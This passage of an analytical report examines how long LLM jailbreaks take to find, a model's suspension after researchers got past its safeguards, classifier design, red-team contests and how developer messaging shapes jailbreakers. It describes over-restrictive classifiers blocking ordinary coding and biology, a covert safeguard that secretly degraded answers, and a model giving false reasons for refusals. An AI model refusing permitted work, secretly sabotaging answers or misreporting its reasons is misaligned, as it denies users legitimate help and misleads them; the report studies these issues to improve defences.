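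The best public figures on how long it takes to find a jailbreak come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Both had safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and an expert found a universal jailbreak for each, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. This took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

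AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort, but the comparison also reflects the time saved by sharing. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, and that figure excludes the time it took to discover the weakness, which nobody recorded. The seven-hour attack required a new method because the later developer had at least made sure that known methods would not be enough.

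If each jailbreak really did take 40 times as long to find, jailbreakers would have to search for 40 times as many hours to keep finding them at the same rate. There is no sign of such an increase among ordinary users. Creo and colleagues found that these users' attempts were stable in older chat logs.

Safeguards have improved unevenly. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and basic methods that anyone could look up still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

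Even within a single model, safeguards can be strong on one subject and weak on others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took testers about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. The speaker suggests this is why a model can look robust in its safety document and then produce toxic text that people quickly post on Twitter. Such posts add to the impression that safeguards always fail.

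Newer models appear considerably harder to jailbreak for help with hacking. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that they made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, only two that each worked on a single task. In Anthropic's own automated test, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8.

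A universal jailbreak may exist even though testers found none in 1,000 hours. If finding one took such testers 333 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in that time. The result therefore makes an average much below 333 hours unlikely, but only for people of similar skill. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first look.

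Automation could also make a community's enthusiasm matter less. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does the searching, a few people with enough computing power could find as many methods as a large forum. Developers can use the same kind of software to find weaknesses first.

### How long a shared method survives

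Measuring L would require recording when each method first appeared and then testing it every day on the same model. Shen and colleagues recorded how long people kept sharing jailbreaks, but people can keep posting a jailbreak long after it has stopped working.

The figures from 2026 mostly measure whether old methods still work on new models. According to Anthropic, one partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 with harmful hacking requests, and the model complied with none. Each request was a single message, so the test did not cover longer conversations.

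OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing against known attacks is a good way to measure whether old methods still work, but a poor way to predict how long people will take to find new ones.

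These results suggest that a new release stops many shared methods from working on the subjects developers defend most heavily. Methods probably last longer on other subjects, because a company has less reason to rush to fix a jailbreak that produces rude jokes than one that helps with a cyberattack.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a method that had barely circulated led to a major product being withdrawn. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. When Fable's classifiers detected a risky request, they passed it to the less capable Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

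Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

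The government's directive cited national security, but Anthropic said it gave no specific details of the concern. On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day that their talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Lutnick also said that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for assessing model security.

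Officials might understandably have worried. According to Anthropic, the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Outsiders got past the safeguards within three days, and officials could not have known right away whether the same method would unlock something worse.

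Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, the company said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that if the government held every company to this standard, new releases would essentially stop, because nobody can make a model that resists every jailbreak. The statement did not mention the code for exploiting a vulnerability, which Anthropic did not describe until 30 June.

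By then, Anthropic had tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the tests. If the result is right, the method gave attackers almost nothing new. That is a good argument against a long suspension, but a weaker one against a short pause to investigate.

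The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, not a statement from the researchers.

Professional testers found the method, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a user forum was involved. Pliny the Liberator had also claimed to have broken Fable 5 that month, but Anthropic traced the government's order to the Amazon report. A norm against posting jailbreaks would not have prevented the suspension. But the suspension did affect jailbreakers' norms, since Pliny cited the threat of further bans when he withheld a method in July.

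### A stricter filter and the people it annoys

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the one method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Some of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only harmless material. The margin also affects programmers doing ordinary work, even though Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block.

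Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before its suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users said it censored basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

Most people who encounter a safeguard like this are probably harmless. At launch, Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose they flag 40,000 of every million sessions, including all 400 that are malicious. Then 99% of the flagged sessions are harmless. If one in a thousand of those harmless sessions leads someone to start looking for a way around the safeguards, every million sessions will produce about 40 such people.

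A stricter filter can therefore raise both the effort a discovery takes (E) and the hours people spend searching (H). If it doubles the effort but the resentment it causes increases searching by half, discoveries still fall by a quarter. The filter fails to reduce discoveries only if searching grows by at least as large a factor as effort. That seems unlikely for a filter that makes an expert's task many times harder, but quite possible for one that blocks a single method and annoys thousands of programmers.

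A fallback should annoy users less than a refusal because they still get an answer from a capable model. A notice explains the switch, so they don't discover later that the system held something back. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users were never going to get Fable without these safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using the weaker Opus 5% of the time was using it all the time.

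That is a sensible way to judge the product, but reactance suggests that users will instead compare it with the Fable 5 they used for three days in June, before it came back stricter. Someone who remembers debugging without interruptions may feel that loss more than the benefit of having the model at all.

### What later Fable releases changed

Anthropic has since relaxed some of the filters. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company worked on a more precise classifier. Anthropic replaced the original classifier in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. People could ask about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, but Fable still would not help with much professional research, including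 virology and drug development.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps people defend their own software. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. It interrupts defensive coding much less often than Fable 5 did, though more often than Anthropic's Opus 5.

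The relaxation did not make Fable 5.1 measurably easier to break. The new version resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. The testing company Trajectory Labs attacked it for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak, though a search that short would rule out only fairly easy ones. These results suggest that making a classifier more accurate, rather than just more lenient, can reduce resentment without giving up protection.

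Fable 5.2, the current version, can still irritate users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. The charge makes searching for jailbreaks more expensive, but users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake must also pay. Anthropic limits the charge to the subjects where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes of this kind, and exempts cybersecurity.

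### Leaving for open-weight models

Users who dislike a filter can also switch to a model without one. Developers train many open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI found that people can remove these refusals cheaply, using basic techniques. Developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so once one person shares a version without refusals, others can use it for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

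Switching to an open-weight model used to mean accepting a much weaker one. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

It is hard to tell how many people have switched for this reason. Even accurate download counts would be a poor measure, because one enthusiast may download a dozen versions without using any, and a website can serve thousands of customers from a single download. People also choose open-weight models for their price or to keep their data private.

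Switching to unrestricted models should change who is left searching for jailbreaks. A writer of erotica who switches no longer has a reason to attack Claude or ChatGPT. Those who stay are more likely to be hobbyists who enjoy the challenge, or people who need abilities that open-weight models lack. The total hours spent searching might fall, but the remaining searchers might be more skilled or more dangerous on average.

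### What safeguards can still limit

A closed model's safeguards do little to prevent harm that people can do just as easily with a freely available model. An adult who is willing to install some software can still get violent fiction, and criminals can pay a service such as Luciferus to install it for them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the method in Amazon's report is a similar case, because Kimi K2.7 belongs to a family of open-weight models.

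Safeguards matter most for abilities that only the newest closed models have. AISI calls the time before those abilities become widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix vulnerable software and governments can prepare. If open-weight models are six months behind, a safeguard needs to hold for about six months. If people find a universal jailbreak every six months on average, the chance that they find none during those six months is 37%, compared with 78% if they find one every two years.

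For many other harms, a little inconvenience may be enough to deter many people. People who used Grok to undress women in photographs only had to type a request under a post. If it had refused, some of them would surely have found and run a model of their own, but many would probably not have bothered. A chatbot's refusal can therefore still prevent some of these images, even though open-weight models can produce them.

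Companies can also watch for misuse of their own services. Anthropic keeps records of Fable conversations for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests, and it can close the accounts involved. Nobody can do this for a model that users run on their own computers. A very strict filter can therefore backfire by driving a dangerous user to a model that no company monitors.

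Developers of open-weight models can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for models that deal with proteins, removing harmful abilities while leaving useful ones largely intact. Further training may undo the protection, but whoever does it would have to supply the missing knowledge, which a model that has only been trained to refuse already has.

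## What developers say about safeguards and how users respond

Developers can't change a community's opinion of their safeguards with a software update, but they often write to users, in usage rules, refusal notices, launch announcements and apologies. Nobody seems to have tested how these messages affect people who share jailbreaks. The best related experiments come from Reddit, where moderators remove posts after people have written them. The fullest record of a developer's messages comes from Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026.

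### Posting the rules

In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, J. Nathan Matias tested whether people behave better when they can see a forum's rules. In a science forum with 13 million subscribers, Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would display an announcement of the rules. In discussions with the announcement, newcomers were over eight percentage points more likely to comply, and their participation rose by 70% on average.

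When more people comment, the total number of violations can rise even though each person breaks the rules less often. Suppose newcomers would normally write 100 comments and half would break a rule. With the announcement, they write 170 comments and 42% break a rule, so violations rise from 50 to about 71. With the same changes in volume and violation rate, violations would fall only if fewer than about 19% of comments originally broke the rules. The share of comments that comply is a better measure of a norm than the total number of violations, which is more useful for measuring harm.

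The rules of a science forum protect newcomers from harassment by other members, which may be why more of them joined in. A chatbot user has no such reason to welcome a rule, and nobody else is there to see whether they follow it. Regular members of a jailbreak forum already know the rules, so posting them should help most with casual users, who may not know that a usage policy covers what they are doing.

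Showing people the rules can also help them avoid a filter. In another randomised trial, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Reddit users saw the relevant rules while writing a post. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%, but removals by human moderators did not clearly change. Moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove the posts that users did submit. The researchers suspect that some users gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others changed the wording just enough to get past the automatic filter.

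On Reddit, a moderator could still catch those reworded posts. A chatbot usually answers without any human check, so a notice that tells users exactly what triggered a classifier would help some of them evade it. Naming the general subject of the block gives honest users most of what they need while helping attackers much less.

### Explaining decisions

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair. The survey can't show that explanations caused this, since forums that explain their decisions may also make better ones.

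Jhaver's team also compared explanations with later behaviour across 32 million Reddit posts. The study's abstract, quoted in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, describes explanations as a way to teach users community norms. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) accept that explanations encourage people to keep taking part, but point out that those people may be learning either to follow the rules or to get around them.

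Explanations also affect people who only see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) matched Reddit users who had seen an explanation for the removal of someone else's content with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one later posted more and interacted more with others. This result concerns activity rather than good behavior, but it is relevant to screenshots of refusals, which reach many people who never made the request.

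Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They classed a user as resistant if moderators removed an unusually large share of the user's later posts. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, and this link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account being too new. Messages that included causal reasoning were associated with less resistance. These findings support giving a reason but keeping it short.

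Zhou and colleagues' finding about length does not necessarily contradict experiments in which people disliked brief chatbot refusals that gave no reason, because those experiments measured how people felt rather than what they did next. Moderators may also write longer messages to the users who behave worst, in which case the bad behavior leads to the long messages rather than the other way around.

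*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) shows that such comparisons can mislead. It examined people whose comments moderators had removed from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. A simple before-and-after comparison found several changes in their behaviour. For three of the hypotheses, a stricter analysis using the delay before moderators acted could not attribute the changes to the removals.

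### Warnings that advertise the problem

A warning that many people break a rule expresses disapproval, but it also publicises the behaviour. Readers may conclude that breaking the rule is normal, that they are unlikely to get caught and that people who obey are missing out. The signs in the Petrified Forest are a famous example, though the evidence from them is weaker than people usually claim.

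Zhou and colleagues offer a little more support. Removal messages that used community-scale numbers were associated with more resistance, and for harmful content this was the strongest link they found between language and resistance. Their software grouped messages by patterns of wording, so it is unclear how many of the numbers described rule-breaking rather than, say, the size of the forum.

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in half a year, a figure that makes misbehaviour sound common. If the company had 100 million accounts (an invented number), it could have reported just as accurately that about 99% of them followed the rules, which would not give that impression.

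However, a reassuring claim that few people try to get past refusals has to be true. About a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain had tried, so a developer that said hardly anyone does would be wrong about them. Many of them would know this from their own experience and might then doubt the company's other claims. Giving figures for a specific serious misuse, such as attempts to build malware, would be safer because it probably involves far fewer people. If no good figure exists, the warning can ask people not to do it and explain who might get hurt.

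### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised in the launch announcement to tell users whenever a classifier passed their request to the weaker model Opus 4.8. The promise covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic described a further safeguard only in the 319-page system card. That safeguard targeted people building the most advanced language models and operated without their being able to see it.

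Willison (2026) preserved the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. If someone asked for help with, say, the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim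 that AI safety is hype that companies use to justify monopoly.

Ball's point also matters for norms about other safeguards. Users who believe that safeguards exist to protect a company's profits can use that belief to justify getting around all of them, including those against weapons, and can see a jailbreak as resistance to a monopolist.

Anthropic reversed the decision the next day and apologised, telling journalists "We made the wrong tradeoff". In a longer explanation on X, which Willison also copied, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly, release it sooner and block fewer harmless requests by mistake. From then on, it said, users would see every switch to Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

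The argument for hiding the safeguard had some merit. Someone who sees a block knows at once that the attempt has failed and can try another, while someone who gets a mediocre answer learns much less. Anthropic also warned that harmless users might see more false alarms while it refined the new, visible version.

A hidden safeguard gives users reason to doubt answers it didn't affect. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the safeguard spoils another 0.03%. For every answer the safeguard spoils, a suspicious user could wrongly blame sabotage for about 167 others. A visible notice removes most of that suspicion, because users who don't see one can conclude that the answer was just bad.

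The apology did not satisfy everyone, because it covered the concealment but left the restriction in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The company gave several reasons for keeping the restriction. The system card cites the danger of speeding up AI developers who lack comparable safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who also wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips. These reasons are compatible, but a critic who already suspects a commercial motive may take the growing list as confirmation.

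The export controls took Fable 5 offline two days after the reversal, so there was little time to see how users responded to the visible version. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode led anyone to start looking for jailbreaks. The critics journalists quoted were prominent researchers with large audiences, and ordinary users may never have heard of the episode.

### Changes that nobody announces

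Anthropic had at least published its policy, though it hid each use of it. With other models, users can see a refusal but cannot tell when the company has changed what the model refuses. Dai and colleagues' monitoring project can detect such changes from outside the company.

In February 2025 OpenAI announced a policy change to prioritize "intellectual freedom", and its later model GPT-5 refused less. But in early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat encyclopedia text about medication abortion. At about that time, Texas legislators passed a bill to let people sue anyone who mails the pills. Dai and colleagues present this as a lead for journalists and researchers to follow. The timing alone can't show that OpenAI was reacting to the bill, and the refusals could also be a side effect of an unrelated update.

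The monitoring also showed that models give doubtful reasons for refusing. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.1 gave the text's length as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. The researchers later shortened such texts and asked again. The model repeated some of them but again refused others as too long, even though it repeated longer texts on other subjects. It also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles.

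A model generates its stated reason for a refusal the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the reason may have little to do with what caused the refusal. The reason looks like an excuse to a user. Someone who finds that a chatbot's explanation is false has good reason to stop taking its refusals seriously, including correct ones. A separate system with information about which classifier intervened can explain the refusal more reliably than the model can.

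A public log of changes to safeguards would deal with part of the problem. The developer could record when it tightened or relaxed a safeguard on a subject, and admit when a change was accidental. Attackers would learn little from a log that general. People who complain about censorship could also dispute specific changes instead of guessing what had changed.

### Boasts and admissions

Anthropic has praised its safeguards and admitted their limits in the same announcements. When it brought Fable 5 back, it wrote that it had launched the model with "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model". It also wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and predicted that people would find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

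The system card was more specific, saying Anthropic expected its hacking classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's testers had already found a jailbreak that worked for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Whether the classifiers held up therefore depends on whether a jailbreak for single questions counts as breaking them, or only one that works reliably for a whole attack.

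When a company calls its safeguards "the strongest ever", jailbreakers may take the claim as a dare, and a screenshot of even one forbidden sentence then looks like proof that the company was wrong. If the company has already said that people will find minor jailbreaks, the same screenshot only confirms what it said. Such a warning would have been a useful defence in the argument over Pliny's claims about Fable 5, but headlines tend to repeat the boast and leave out the qualification.

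Admitting weakness is also risky, because it supports the belief that safeguards always fail and are worth trying to break. A specific forecast seems better than either extreme. In it, the company would state what kind of failure to expect, how much work a serious one should take and what it will do about it. No known experiment compares how these messages affect users, so this preference rests on reasoning alone.

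### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

Some developers invite attacks and pay for the successful ones. The 100,000 attempts that Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch came from a public contest, which it ran with the company Gray Swan alongside a private one. Participants averaged one attempt every 36 seconds over roughly 1,000 hours, so presumably many were quick tries. Only two attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks.

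According to the system card, those 100,000 attempts targeted Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. The private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed these limits in the system card, but its launch announcement gave only the 100,000 total.

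A prize for finding jailbreaks can lead hobbyists to use their skills to help the developer. It offers the same competition and bragging rights as a forum, but entrants must report what they find privately to win. When a respected jailbreaker enters, followers may also come to see reporting as something skilled people do.

A prize for success motivates people less as safeguards improve. If each of the two successful jailbreaks had earned $10,000 (an invented figure), participants would have made an average of $20 an hour, but nearly all of them would have made nothing. Anthropic ran into this problem in the private contest and continued it with hourly pay, partly because it worried that people would lose interest in such a hard task.

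Forums reward their members far more readily than contests do, because a rude joke from a supposedly strict model can earn upvotes in minutes. A contest that pays only for getting a model to help with serious hacking gives the user who elicited that joke no reason to report it. Contests may also introduce newcomers to circumventing safeguards and give them practice.

A contest may reduce public jailbreaking if most entrants were already posting jailbreaks, because it may redirect their efforts. But if most were new to jailbreaking, the contest has trained new attackers, some of whom will later post what they know. Organisers could find out which is the case by asking entrants to link their forum accounts and comparing their posts in the months before and after the contest. Without such data, organisers can tell from the number of attempts only that a contest is popular.

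### A scale for judging severity

People use "jailbreak" for anything from getting a model to tell a rude joke to getting its help with an attack on a hospital. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rank jailbreaks by severity. The scale covers only hacking and runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

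| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

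The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for instance if it has no quick way to fix the problem, but cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the assessor assigns CJS-0 and stops scoring.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Amazon's method for Fable 5 would probably also have scored zero if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

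The discoverability score measures how publishing a jailbreak method makes it more dangerous, which jailbreakers seldom discuss. A member who keeps a serious jailbreak private while the developer fixes it keeps its severity lower, and could take pride in that. But people who want status may prefer a higher score, and the simplest way to get one is to post the method. Developers could avoid rewarding this by praising finders based on the score a jailbreak had when they reported it.

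Developers who use the scale to grade jailbreaks of their own products have a reason to find that other models could have done the same. Grades from outside assessors with access to the evidence would be more convincing, particularly to governments deciding whether to restrict a model.

Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model, is a popular target for extraction, but the company said in the same post that it does not try to prevent this because it publishes the instructions itself.

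### Protecting people who test in good faith

Reporting programmes work only if people are willing to use them. OpenAI's rules prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards, so an independent tester may break the rules on the first attempt, before finding anything to report. The tester could then lose their account or fear legal action. These risks deter people with a career and reputation to protect more than they deter anonymous fraudsters. If developers promised not to sue or ban people who test responsibly, they would remove an obstacle for the people they most want to hear from.

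In its post about the severity scale, Anthropic notes that security experts have long considered it beneficial to find software flaws and disclose them responsibly, because defenders gain more than attackers do. This precedent applies imperfectly to jailbreaks, because a software company can often repair a flaw completely, but blocking one jailbreak may leave a dozen variants working.

The main worry is that protecting testers would also protect others, since anyone caught with malware could claim to have been testing. Anthropic faces the same difficulty when people ask Fable 5 for help breaking into a system. Professionals do this legitimately every day, and their work may differ from an attacker's only in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5 blocks such requests until Anthropic has better ways to identify people it can trust.

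A protection scheme can avoid this difficulty by basing protection on testers' actions rather than their stated intentions. It could require them to register first, attack only sample tasks that the developer supplies, stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, and report privately. A fraudster gains little from this, because fraud involves using the output on a victim. Anyone who posts a working method before reporting it would not qualify either.

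However, a developer that decides who may register can keep out its critics, and it could use private reporting to hide embarrassing findings. An independent registrar and a fixed date after which testers may publish would reduce both risks, though it is hard to justify letting testers publish a dangerous method that still works. There seems to be no data on how many more reports such protection would produce.

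### Tone

OpenAI uses the phrase "intellectual freedom" and Anthropic apologizes for false alarms, both in an attempt to sound less scolding. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it conceded that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined the company the month before, publicly called them "a little too trigger-happy". Admissions like these let users be annoyed with a safeguard without concluding that its developers despise them.

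Promising freedom is riskier than admitting faults, because it can strengthen users' reactance to a later refusal. A user who had heard about OpenAI's new policy and then found that GPT-5 would not repeat an article about abortion pills would have had reason to complain about both the refusal and the broken promise.

In the Reddit data, Zhou and colleagues found that users resisted moderation messages less when the tone was warm and sociable, but more when the message addressed them directly in positive terms. Users also complied more and withdrew less after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator, and the gap was widest for harmful content. The researchers suggest that people see a bot's message as applying a rule and a human's as a personal judgement.

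If that is right, developers might do better with a plain system notice than with a refusal in the chatbot's voice, which can sound like a person's disapproval. The notice Fable 5 shows when it switches models already comes close to this. The comparison with Reddit is loose, though, because people there could tell bots from humans by their usernames, while chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine.

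### The messages that the evidence favours

| Message | Best evidence for it | Confidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule where people will see it | Matias's randomised trial | Moderate for casual users, low for forum regulars |
| Name the subject of a block but not the exact trigger | *Post Guidance for Online Communities* | Moderate |
| Give a short, true reason | Jhaver and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Moderate for fairness, low for later behaviour |
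| Tell users whenever a safeguard changes an answer | The backlash over Fable 5 | High for trust, low for jailbreaking |
| Avoid suggesting that everyone breaks the rule | The Petrified Forest signs | Low, but it costs almost nothing |
| Forecast some failures instead of boasting | Reasoning only | Low |
| Reward and protect private reporting | Anthropic's contests, which measured attempts and not norms | Low |

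Honest notices and true reasons are worth giving even if they don't affect jailbreaking, because people who pay for a service deserve to know what it is doing. The other messages need testing, which a company with millions of users could do quickly.

Developers could start by testing the notice users see after a classifier blocks a request. They could randomly assign users to the current notice or to one that names the subject, gives a one-sentence reason and offers a button for reporting a mistake. Over the next 30 days, reviewers who didn't know which notice each user had seen would judge whether the user tried to get around a safeguard. They should count users who rephrase a harmless request separately from those who use a general jailbreak.

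The trial would have to be large. If 4% of users normally made such an attempt and the new notice cut this to 3.5%, the developer would need about 23,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If classifiers intervened as often as Fable 5's did at launch, a few million sessions should supply that many users.

The developer should also record who stops using the service, because a user who leaves for an unrestricted model will make no further attempts and would otherwise be counted as a success. At the end, the developer could survey participants on how many other users they think get around safeguards and whether they think other users would approve of it. The answers would show whether the notice had changed a norm or only discouraged a few attempts.

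Assigning notices to individuals will miss part of the effect, because people in both groups read the same forums and may see each other's screenshots. The developer could reduce this problem by giving everyone in a country or language group the same notice and comparing many such groups. It should publish the plan in advance and the results whatever they are, so that other companies don't repeat a failure they never heard about.
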